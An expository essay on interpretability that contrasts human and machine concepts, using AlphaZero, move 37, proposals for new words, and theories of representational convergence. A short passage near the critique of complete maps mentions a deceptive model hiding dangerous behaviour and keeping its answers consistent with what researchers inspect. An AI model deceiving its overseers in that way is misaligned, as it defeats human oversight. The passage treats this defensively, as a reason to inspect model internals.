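# Human and machine concepts: what they share, what each lacks, and what explanation can convey

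## Two sets of concepts that partly overlap

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. Because no one writes the resulting method by hand, researchers have to work it out afterwards. To make sense to someone, their explanation must use concepts that person has or can acquire.

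A common diagram of the difficulty shows two overlapping circles, one for the machine's concepts and one for the concepts of the person trying to understand it. Explanation is fairly easy in the overlap, because person and machine group things in much the same way there. Each concept outside the overlap belongs to only one of them.

### What counts as a concept

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". They study AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They use "knowledge" to mean information that helps with a task, and "unit" to mean that it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out beaks on birds. One can test whether something is a concept in this sense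 by trying to pass it on to another agent, a person or a program, and checking whether that agent does better at the task.

Other definitions start from grouping cases. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, list "equivalence classes, evaluations, skills". An equivalence class is a set of cases that count as the same for some purpose. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, give the most exact version. They treat a concept as a function that assigns a number to every chess position, for example 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise.

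These definitions are more compatible than they seem. A function that assigns each position a 1 or a 0 sorts all positions into two groups, and that sorting amounts to knowledge if it helps somebody win. The definitions share an idea that can serve as a working definition: a concept is a way of grouping or distinguishing things that its holder can apply to new cases. Someone who has memorized a hundred photographs of beaks but can't recognize the beak on a new bird does not have the concept of a beak.

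### Finding concepts inside a network

Researchers can study a person's concepts by watching how that person talks and sorts things. With a network, they can also look inside. As the network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can read every activation, but the activations aren't labeled with what they represent.

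A representation is a pattern in the activations that reliably tracks something and affects what the model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt a stricter test from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so removing it should worsen performance. The model must also be able to get the property wrong, so a researcher should be able to make the model mistake one input for another by copying in activations from the other input.

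Many concepts seem to vary along a direction in the space of a network's activations. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Schut and colleagues assume this about AlphaZero. They call it a strong assumption, cite a good deal of evidence for it, and accept that it may make them miss concepts the network stores in another way.

To test whether a layer carries a particular concept, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the concept from the layer's activations. McGrath and colleagues ran AlphaZero on every position from 100,000 human games. For each layer, they then used up to 100,000 of these positions to fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts, for example, whether the player to move is in check, without changing AlphaZero. The board position already determines whether the king is in check, so the layers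 only put that information into a form that a simple probe can read. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows correlation, not causation. A successful probe therefore meets Harding's condition about information but doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

A probe can also search only for concepts that people already have, because someone has to specify the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the activations into many features, few of them active at once, and researchers then label each feature. This can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. The method is still not neutral, because its users assume that features are sparse and lie along directions, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. Researchers also draw the labels from a human vocabulary.

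### The three regions

Let C_M be the set of concepts that a given machine has, and C_H the set that a given human interpreter has. The interpreter has to be a particular person at a particular time. A grandmaster's C_H contains chess concepts that a beginner's does not, and the beginner's can grow. The diagram then has three regions:

- shared concepts, in both sets (C_M ∩ C_H);
- machine-only concepts, which the machine uses and the interpreter does not now have (C_M \ C_H);
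- human-only concepts, which the interpreter has and the machine does not (C_H \ C_M).

Humans and AlphaZero share the concept of being in check. AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet McGrath and colleagues could detect this concept and many others by training probes on its activations. For many of these concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly.

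"Shared" concepts usually match closely but not exactly. Hewitt and colleagues expect that careful inspection would reveal differences even between concepts that seem the same. They cite the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI language model whose activity correlated with how positive or negative a text was. The name encourages people to think that the network learned what they mean by sentiment, but it may have learned something that only partly overlaps with it. AlphaZero is a similar case. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, uses a formula to score the threats on the board. During training, AlphaZero's activations came to track that score more closely, then less closely as the program got stronger still.

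Human chess players have a concept of a tired opponent, and one who notices that the opponent is tired may steer for complications. AlphaZero had no way to learn this concept, because its input consists of the current position, the preceding ones and details such as castling rights, and it trained only against itself. Values are more serious candidates for human-only concepts. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim (2023) discusses them using the Korean word *jeong*, an affection stronger than liking and weaker than love, never romantic, that grows only with time. Explaining it properly would require explaining a good deal of Korean culture. Kim argues that people and machines have far less in common than two human cultures do, and that machines may not yet be able to express some of what people value at all.

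### Move 37

The standard example of the machine-only region comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Almost all the commentators agreed that no human would have played its 37th move in the second game. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying. He lost that game, and the match by four games to one. Google later put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

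According to Dean (2026) in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, that number comes from a network DeepMind had first trained to imitate strong players, using about 30 million human moves from an online Go server. The network gives each possible move in a position a probability, and it gave move 37 about 1 in 10,000. The figure measures how unlike human play the move was, but it doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose it.

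AlphaGo needed more than imitation to find the move. DeepMind improved the imitating network through more than a million games of self-play, then used another 30 million games to train a second network that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. At each turn AlphaGo searched ahead, using the imitating network to select candidate moves and the second network to help score the resulting positions. If the positions after a move score well enough, such a search can choose it even if human players would hardly consider it.

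This makes it less obvious that a concept lies behind move 37. Schut and colleagues, who use the move as their prominent example of what only machines know, name three possible sources of superhuman play: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. Sheer computing power might account for a single surprising move, but a concept would also have to indicate in which other positions the same kind of move is right. Hewitt and colleagues write that AlphaGo may have had a general concept, a pattern it recognized on the board, and that people have yet to understand it. Kim allows that players may be able to explain the move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but says they do not know how to generalize it.

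Rarity is also a poor guide to which region a move belongs in, because a human can play a move as improbable as AlphaGo's. Lee's move 78 helped him win the fourth game, and *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's own account of the project, gives it the same odds as AlphaGo's move, 1 in 10,000.

### Where the picture comes from

Kim presented the two overlapping spaces in a 2022 invited talk at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim placed move 37 in the region that only machines can represent and proposed a language between people and AI systems to enlarge the overlap. Kim expected to need many such languages for different kinds of task, probably none much like a human language. In the abstract, ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*, Kim says the language will be useful, though not perfect.

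The diagram next appeared in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint on AlphaZero by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including Kim. The journal version, published in March 2025, labels the circles M and H. These circles include concepts, knowledge and the capabilities that go with it, so they are broader than C_M and C_H, which include only concepts. A machine that plays better only because it looks further ahead has something in M that people lack, but it may have no concept that they lack. The journal version also criticizes most interpretability research for trying to force everything in M into the overlap. It aimed to find chess concepts outside the overlap and teach them to grandmasters.

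In a position paper for the 2025 ICML conference, Hewitt and colleagues, again including Kim, built on the diagram to argue that if people and machines have different concepts, people should coin neologisms, new words for concepts that existing words do not pick out concisely. Kim contributed to all three versions of this basic picture, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

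The notation C_M and C_H comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also divided the machine-only region, C_M \ C_H. Some concepts in it are merely unfamiliar, and a good explanation or some effort would bring them into C_H. Others might remain machine-only whatever anyone tries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts and write C_A for the set of them. They describe alien concepts both as "effectively untranslatable" and as "fundamentally incomprehensible". The first description is weaker and easier to investigate. Under it, a concept is alien if nobody can in practice translate it into human terms or teach it. Hewitt and colleagues use the word differently, calling the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero "alien, but learnable". By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, those concepts were machine-only but not alien, because people could learn them.

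### Three ways of lacking a concept

A small example shows how much the phrase "does not have the concept" can cover. An object can have or lack each of three attributes, a, b and c. There are eight objects, one for each combination, and all are equally likely. The machine's concept is "an odd number of these attributes are present".

| | c absent | c present |
|---|---|---|
| neither a nor b | no | yes |
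| a only | yes | no |
| b only | yes | no |
| both a and b | no | yes |

Suppose first that somebody can see all three attributes and can count, but has no word for the objects in the "yes" cells. This person can sort every object correctly, so by the working definition they already have the concept. Lacking the word is still inconvenient, and a new word solves that problem. Hewitt and colleagues ask readers to imagine describing a house each time instead of saying "house", and doing without compounds such as "houseboat".

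Having no short description is worse. Someone who sees all three attributes but has no notion of odd and even can still be given the rule as a list of cases: a alone, b alone, c alone, or all three together. The list is correct, but no list of this kind can be shorter, because changing any one attribute always changes the answer, so every entry has to mention all three. For n attributes the list has 2^(n−1) entries, which is four here and 524,288 for twenty attributes, too many for anyone to learn or use. With the word "odd", the description takes one line however many attributes there are. So whether a machine's concept has a short description depends on what else is already in C_H. This person needs a lesson about odd and even numbers, and a name for the grouping would help little without it.

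Now suppose the person understands odd and even but cannot perceive c. Say an object has a and lacks b. If c is absent the answer is yes, if c is present it is no, and the two cases are equally likely. Every row of the table likewise has one "yes" and one "no", so P(odd | a, b) = 1/2 for all four combinations of a and b. Together, a and b provide zero bits of information about the answer, while all three attributes determine it. The person can understand the sentence "an odd number of these are present" and still do no better than chance. Neither a new word nor a longer description in terms of a and b will help.

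An instrument that detects c would help. So would the machine's answers, because anyone who sees a and b and learns the machine's answer can work out whether c is present. This works only for objects the machine has already classified.

The odd-number rule is an extreme case. If the machine's concept had been "at least two of these are present", a and b would settle the answer whenever both were present or both absent, and the person could be right three times in four. An unobserved concept can also create relations between known concepts that cannot all be made consistent. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study such cases in *Concept frustration* and report that they can detect these contradictions in the representations of large models. A check of that sort would miss the odd-number rule, because to someone who cannot perceive c, the values of a and b and the machine's answers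 look like three unrelated coin tosses.

### Where the views part

One of the four main views rejects the picture of two sets. The other three accept it but disagree about what the regions contain and whether their borders can move.

Researchers disagree about whether alien concepts exist at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people could understand all or most of what matters in the behavior of such systems. They call this explanatory optimism and leave the arguments for it to later work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) treats human cognition as only a partial measure of what a system can represent, so some representations may have no human counterpart. In terms of the eight objects, the disagreement is about whether there is any real c that no instrument or explanation can reach.

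People also disagree about whether the overlap grows as machines become more capable. Studies of representational alignment, the degree to which two minds or systems judge the same things to be similar, are relevant here. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines surpass human performance, though they concede that it could seem to narrow while machines are still approaching that level. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a result consistent with this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. In a network that plays at grandmaster level, the early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, and the deeper layers with only 50–65%. However, this result compares layers within one network, while the dispute is about weaker and stronger machines.

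Another question is whether language can convey what is missing. Hewitt and colleagues grant that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, though at tedious length, and they want new words for brevity. Anyone who thinks that some machine concepts depend on something like the invisible c will doubt that even a long description could convey them.

Even a concept that someone can put into words may be too hard for people to learn. Schut and colleagues had four grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters then chose the same moves as the program more often than before, but according to Kim there were some concepts that none of them learned.

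## The view that new words and teaching can close the gap

Hewitt and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that people and machines conceptualize the world differently at many levels of abstraction. If that is right, understanding a model and controlling it are both problems of communication. People need to learn machine concepts (C_M) to understand the model, and they need to teach it human concepts (C_H), such as what makes an answer safe or a piece of code good, to control it. According to a forum post, *is interpretability for control or for science*, Kim calls the transfer of concepts from machine to person interpretability and the reverse controllability. Kim also expects people to benefit from learning machine concepts in medicine and science as well as in Go.

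Part of this idea goes back at least to 1988, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed calling a learning program "ultra-strong" if it could also teach people to perform better. As *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) points out, Michie's scheme seems to cover only communication from machine to person, and it has no way to assess whether the person found the message intelligible.

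The premise requires only that some differences between human and machine concepts matter, so the many human chess concepts that researchers have detected in AlphaZero do not refute it. Some researchers expect the differences to disappear as models grow, in which case the premise would lose most of its practical importance.

### What a new word can do

Two grandmasters discussing a game can say "fork" for a move that attacks two pieces at once. Chess players developed such words together over many games and discussions, and without them the conversation would be very long. Hewitt and colleagues expect people who study AlphaZero to need a similar vocabulary for its concepts. They distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it, and say that a new word provides only the reference. Similarly, naming a newly observed disease lets doctors collect cases and argue about causes before anyone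 knows what the disease is.

New words should also help researchers find a useful level of abstraction. Researchers can already write down every calculation a network performs on an input, but nobody thinks that this amounts to understanding it. At the other extreme, they can say that AlphaZero will give up material for a positional advantage, which is interesting but too vague to help anyone decide when to trust the program or how to control it.

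Hewitt and colleagues look for the level in between by considering which words stay in use. People would hardly ever reuse a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and a listener would learn nothing from a word that applied to everything. Successful words fall between these extremes, though some, like "doomscroll", are fairly precise and others, like "vibe", are vaguer.

This explains well why established words are useful, but a word that a researcher has just coined has not been through that selection. Whoever picks the examples that define it also sets its level of abstraction, and may choose a poor one. The argument therefore supports coining many words and keeping the ones that people continue to use, which requires a community of users and some time.

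Hewitt and colleagues also worry that researchers enjoy finding human-like concepts in networks and so find them too easily. They would call the sentiment neuron's concept "sentiment_M", as a reminder that it may not be the human one. As evidence of the bias, they ask why, if researchers had really found a concept of safety inside models, the teams that train models to be safe weren't using it. That is suggestive at most, since a model could have the concept even if it were a poor tool for training.

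New labels have drawbacks too. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) says that a human concept and a machine concept should share a name only if a person can predict how the machine's representation will change when the human concept changes, for example when somebody deletes the dog from a picture. It also says that slight differences in meaning are unlikely to have major effects on communication. When the person's predictions are correct, "dog" is a better label than the new "dog_M", because the person can use what they already know about dogs. The new label is useful when the predictions fail, but it can also introduce a bias, because people tend to assume that anything with a name is a single thing.

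A new word can combine with old ones. Suppose "good_M" names what a model treats as a good answer, and this matches the human idea except about how long an answer should be. A user could then ask for an answer that is good_M but short, and easily check the result. Hewitt and colleagues count a word as a success if people can communicate something useful with it. They concede that this does not solve the problem of faithfulness, or whether an explanation reflects the concepts the model really uses.

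A word can also pass their test when people can use it but don't understand it. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a later post on the same research, reports that a model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned from one-sentence answers, and that asking for "a lack answer" did produce a terse reply.

### Concepts within the learner's reach

A word for a concept is little use to someone who isn't ready to learn the concept. Hewitt and colleagues use an idea from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky to say which concepts new words should name. In *Mind in Society* (1978), Vygotsky defines the zone of proximal development as the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve "under adult guidance or in collaboration with more capable peers". A concept is a good candidate for a new word if it lies outside the learner's present understanding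 but inside this zone.

How easily someone learns a new concept depends on what they already know. Someone who can count but has never thought about odd and even can learn the concept of an odd number of attributes in a few minutes, by putting the attributes in pairs and checking whether one is left over. A child who cannot yet count needs other lessons first. Hewitt and colleagues note that Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to chess champions, who had a better chance than other players of grasping superhuman strategies.

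The zone also moves as a person learns. When they learn a concept c, C_H becomes C_H ∪ {c}, which can bring further concepts within reach. Vygotsky's example is the four arithmetic operations, which provide the basis for much more complex thinking later. Many such steps could lead someone to concepts that were far out of reach at first, but a chain of learnable steps may not exist for every concept in C_M. An alien concept would be one that no such chain reaches in practice.

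Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a machine that leads someone along such a chain. A chess program built on a language model would talk with a player to work out what the player already understands, perhaps sacrifices but not complex positional play. It would then introduce a concept under a coined name, super_chess_37, set puzzles designed around it and answer the player's questions. Kim and colleagues admit that such teaching would be hard to evaluate, because the pupil's replies shape the lesson and different pupils would get different lessons.

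Vygotsky's zone of proximal development has a serious weakness as a guide to what people can learn from machines. He defines it by what a learner can do with help, so the only sure way to find out whether a concept lies inside it is to try teaching the concept. If the lesson fails, the concept may be outside the zone, or the teaching may have been bad. In addition, Vygotsky's helpers were adults and more capable peers, who share most of the learner's concepts, while a model may not.

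### Teaching as part of explanation

*Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (Ayonrinde, 2025) treats teaching as part of interpretability. Ayonrinde argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the interpreter and effectively communicated. The paper also argues that current research on the mechanisms inside networks focuses mainly on faithfulness and should pay more attention to the interpreter.

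The proposed remedy, which Ayonrinde calls Concept Enrichment, is to enlarge C_H. Its two forms, Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation, both use the AI's representations to teach the interpreter new and useful concepts. In the first, the learning comes before the explanation. The second is named after Socrates, who taught by asking questions.

Lessons of this kind take time, but the interpreter can reuse a new concept whenever it comes up in another explanation.

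### Explanatory optimism

Whether teaching could eventually convey everything important depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behavior, provided the intelligence falls within some "explanatory complexity class", and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that people have enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. They don't define the complexity class or say how to measure "most".

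The conjecture requires only that people could learn the machine's concepts from the right explanation, even if that explanation were very hard to find. People and machines need not arrive at the same concepts independently.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the conjecture without arguing for it, but they explain why it matters. If most of a model's concepts are beyond human understanding, researchers who study its mechanisms should consider working on something else, and people may end up living in a world built on knowledge that no human has. These are reasons to investigate the conjecture and hope it is true, but they do not make it more likely.

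Ayonrinde and Jaburi also draw an analogy from the work of the physicist David Deutsch. Just as a universal computer can simulate any other computer, some intelligences may be able to understand any other intelligence of the same class. But simulating something is much easier than understanding it. A person with enough paper and patience could work through a network's arithmetic by hand and get the right output without learning anything about why the network gives it. They also say that a record of the whole computation proves what the network outputs for a given input but is typically a poor explanation, neither concise nor illuminating.

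They therefore expect a human-understandable explanation to be relatively short. They suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and should not depend on the number of input examples. This limit still allows explanations far too long for anyone to read. If the length grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.9, the explanation of a model with 100 billion parameters could run to about 8 billion symbols.

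The case for new words requires only that people can learn some useful machine-only concepts, a much weaker claim than explanatory optimism. The grandmasters' progress with AlphaZero's moves is evidence that a few such concepts exist.

### Whether existing words are enough

People often learn new things without new words, by combining familiar words into a longer description. Critics of neologisms conclude that interpretability needs only a good way to translate machine concepts into ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may be possible for any concept, so their reply is about whether it is practical.

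New words help partly by reducing repetition. Using an L-word description k times takes kL words, while giving it once and then using a single new word takes about L + k. For a hundred-word description used fifty times, that is 5,000 words without the new word and about 150 with it.

The description can also be very long. With ten yes-or-no attributes instead of three, someone with no word for odd or even would have to state the odd-number rule by listing 2^9 = 512 cases joined by "or".

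Now let this person coin words along the way. Call the attributes a_1 to a_10. Let p_2 mean "exactly one of a_1 and a_2 is present", let p_3 mean "exactly one of p_2 and a_3 holds", and so on:

p_k = (p_(k−1) and not a_k) or (a_k and not p_(k−1))

The last word, p_10, is the machine's concept. The nine definitions have two cases each, for a total of 18 instead of 512. With twenty attributes, 38 cases would replace more than half a million. Each word is also easy to learn from the one before it.

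The comparison exaggerates the benefit of new words, because English offers much more than lists joined by "or". One could tell the same person to start with a coin showing tails, turn it over once for each attribute that is present, and answer "yes" if it ends up showing heads. That takes one sentence and no new word. The description needed 512 cases because it used a very limited language, and English descriptions of real models' concepts need not be nearly as long.

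The right word can make a description much shorter than a list of 512 cases, but the list is still correct, so the example does not show that existing language leaves anything out. The title of Hewitt and colleagues' paper says that we "can't" understand AI using our existing vocabulary, and the later post calls current human languages "not up to the challenge". Against this objection, the paper defends only the weaker claim that relying on existing words would be impractical.

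A description can be too impractical to serve as an explanation. The list of cases doubles in length with every added attribute, just as the number of possible inputs does, so it exceeds Ayonrinde and Jaburi's suggested limit. A person can also understand a description without acquiring the concept. Hewitt and colleagues explain the Dutch word *gezelligheid* as a sense of warmth, coziness and sometimes friendship in a social context. An English speaker understands this at once but may still misjudge which cafés a Dutch person would call *gezellig*. Hearing the word applied to many different places would probably help more than a longer definition. If people can learn machine concepts from examples, then examples could also supply what the definition of a new word for such a concept leaves out.

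### Complete maps and exact mechanisms

Other critics want more detail rather than more words. Some want a complete map of a model that shows every feature, every circuit (a group of connected parts that carries out part of the computation) and what each one does. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this approach does not scale well to larger models, which have more circuits and features. They add that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but that this has not been enough to understand it in any meaningful way.

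The worm is not a very good comparison, because a wiring diagram shows which cells connect, whereas the proposed map would also give the function of each part. Researchers can also read every activation in a network exactly and change any part at will, which biologists cannot do with a worm. The point about scale is better. Automation might make the map easier to produce, but a reader faced with a million correctly described features would still need to know which ones to look at and how they work together. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which sets out a different research agenda, says sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them. It also suggests having AI agents make claims about models that people can test.

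A complete map has an advantage over any vocabulary, because people coin words only for things they have noticed. If a model is deceptive, its dangerous behavior may be among the things nobody has noticed. Kim and colleagues, who include two of the three proponents of neologisms, largely accept this. They write that teaching through conversation may miss important behavior in a deceptive model, and that methods that inspect the model's internals may be better suited to high-stakes safety work.

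The most demanding critics want an exact account of the mechanism with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues ask whether that means describing layers, circuits, individual units, the code, the silicon chip or the atoms in the silicon. Nobody wants an account at the level of atoms, so everyone accepts some abstraction. Hewitt and colleagues add that researchers don't consider human abilities when they break a network into components, so the components may lie outside anyone's zone of proximal development, the range of things a person can learn with help.

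The argument about atoms refutes only an extreme position, since a researcher can agree that some abstraction is unavoidable and still want much less of it than everyday words involve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a better account, in which the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Someone who has to guarantee the behavior of a safety-critical system may need a highly precise explanation, while a rougher one might be enough for monitoring or steering a model. Maximum precision is not ideal, because it would capture a lot of noise.

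Researchers could also combine conversation with inspection. Kim and colleagues imagine questioning a model while disabling or amplifying parts of it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. To deceive the researchers, the model would have to keep its answers consistent with what they could see happening inside it.

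## The view that capable systems converge on the same concepts

A second view holds that much of this teaching will be unnecessary, because people and machines will come to share most concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues, who reject this view, call it "automatic convergence." Its supporters point out that the overlap, C_M ∩ C_H, has grown quickly. Within a few years, models went from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poems and working code. They argue that if bigger models and more data keep enlarging the overlap, the machine-only region will shrink and eventually vanish.

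A trend is a weak basis for a forecast unless there is some reason for it to continue. In two lines of research, the proposed reason is that the world itself favors some ways of representing it. If so, learners with different designs and training should form much the same representations.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn different tasks from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one event, so a network that learns from enough photographs and another that learns from enough text should both come to model the events behind them.

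Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is the variety of tasks. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so networks that can do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. The second is size. If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to express it, while two small networks may learn different approximations. The third is a bias toward simplicity. A very large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones, and there are fewer of those.

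They also prove convergence for an idealized world made up of separate events. A network in this world learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This quantity is high when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do, so a network trained on pictures learns the same similarities as one trained on sentences.

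Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences do not match one to one. No caption conveys everything about watching a total solar eclipse, for example, and it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that the information two networks' inputs share limits how closely their representations can match.

One way to measure agreement between two networks is to compare which items each network treats as similar. Suppose that an image model's three nearest neighbors for a photograph of a dog are photographs of a wolf, a cat and a horse. A language model is given captions of the same photographs, and its three nearest neighbors for the dog are the wolf, the cat and a leash. The models share two of the three neighbors, so this item scores 2/3. The average over all items is called the mutual nearest-neighbor score and runs from 0 to 1. The two networks need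 to share only the list of items.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They grouped the models by performance on a range of visual tasks and found that models in the better-performing groups represented images more similarly to each other. They then compared vision models with language models on pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models.

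However, the highest agreement of this kind was only about 0.16. The test used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbors for each, so chance would give about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The models therefore agreed about sixteen times as often as expected by chance, but still disagreed about more than eight neighbors in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

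They also limit the hypothesis to systems that have to do well at many tasks. A system built for one purpose may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality in general. AlphaGo and AlphaZero are systems of that kind, so machine-only concepts in Go or chess would not refute the hypothesis.

### Natural abstractions

The other argument is based on the structure of the environment. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that many different kinds of mind will come to use them. For example, anyone predicting how one part of a container of gas will behave from measurements of another part needs the temperature and very little else.

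An old difficulty with this idea is that two theories can make exactly the same predictions and still explain them with quite different hidden quantities. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one theory's hidden quantity must be computable from the other's. They call such a quantity a latent, meaning something that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes.

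Here is a small case. Two envelopes contain one card each. A coin toss decides whether both cards are red or both are blue, and each card also has a number on it, drawn separately. Call the first card X_1 and the second X_2. Suppose that the machine's latent, L_M, is the color. It meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the color is known, seeing one card reveals nothing further about the other.
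- Redundancy: either card on its own is enough to reveal the color.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it meets both conditions. Suppose a person makes the same predictions about the cards and has their own latent, L_H, that also satisfies mediation. L_H might be the color, the color together with the number on the first card, or something else, but it must determine the color. If it left the color open, a red first card would still imply a red second card, so L_H would not explain the connection between the cards.

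The converse of the theorem also holds. Suppose L_M is "the color and the number on the first card". This satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because the second card does not show the first card's number. A person whose L_H is only the color cannot work out L_M. In general, the person can use either X_1 or X_2 as a latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. A latent that is computable from every L_H that satisfies mediation must therefore be computable from X_1 alone and from X_2 alone, which is what redundancy requires. So if both parties make the same predictions about X_1 and X_2 and both latents satisfy mediation, L_M is guaranteed to be a function of L_H exactly when L_M is natural.

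Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem also covers approximate ones. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

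Some concepts are far from natural. One example is the earlier rule, "an odd number of the attributes a, b and c are present", where X_1 is the pair a and b, and X_2 is c. Neither part alone reveals the answer, so redundancy fails. Mediation fails too, because a and b determine c once the answer is known, even though the attributes start out unrelated. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that someone else's concepts can express this one.

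The theorem's assumptions matter even more when one party is a superhuman system, which predicts some things better than people do and so makes different predictions about them. A grandmaster and AlphaZero will expect different outcomes from many chess positions, so the theorem does not apply there. It can still apply to the parts of the world that people and the system predict equally well, since Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about X_1 and X_2. It therefore supports convergence most strongly for ordinary concepts, such as temperature, and least for the concepts that would give a machine its advantage.

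The conclusion also doesn't imply that the person has the machine's concept. If L_M is a function of L_H, the person has enough information to work out L_M, but the function may be hard to find or compute. The odd-number rule, for example, is hard to find or compute for someone who sees all three attributes but has no notion of odd and even.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these contain the least information that still explains the connection. This expectation is reasonable, but they do not prove it. As evidence that minds do converge, they mention that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognize, and that Huh and colleagues found agreement between networks. Because they cite this last finding, the two arguments for convergence rest partly on the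 same data.

### Recalculating the agreement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size even when the networks have nothing in common, which weakens the evidence for convergence.

Width and depth can both raise the similarity score that unrelated networks get by chance. A wider network describes each item with more numbers, which makes unrelated networks look similar when the number of items is limited. This affects measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the full table of similarities between items in one network with the same table in the other. For d numbers per item and n items, the chance score of such a measure grows roughly as d/n, and in the Wikipedia comparison d/n went as high as 8. Depth matters because researchers usually compare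 every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so the best chance match tends to be higher.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that each picture has the wrong caption, then rerunning the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Repeating this many times shows which scores can arise by chance. If a score s must exceed a threshold t to be clearly above chance, the corrected score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20.

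Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on the overall arrangement or exact distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things.

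Other researchers have since disputed which features of models' representations converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important difference is between relations and distances, and that scale matters little. The researchers compared the shortest network of links connecting all the items in each model, which they regard as a global structure, and found that stronger models agreed more about these links too. The trend flattened when they also required the lengths of the links to match.

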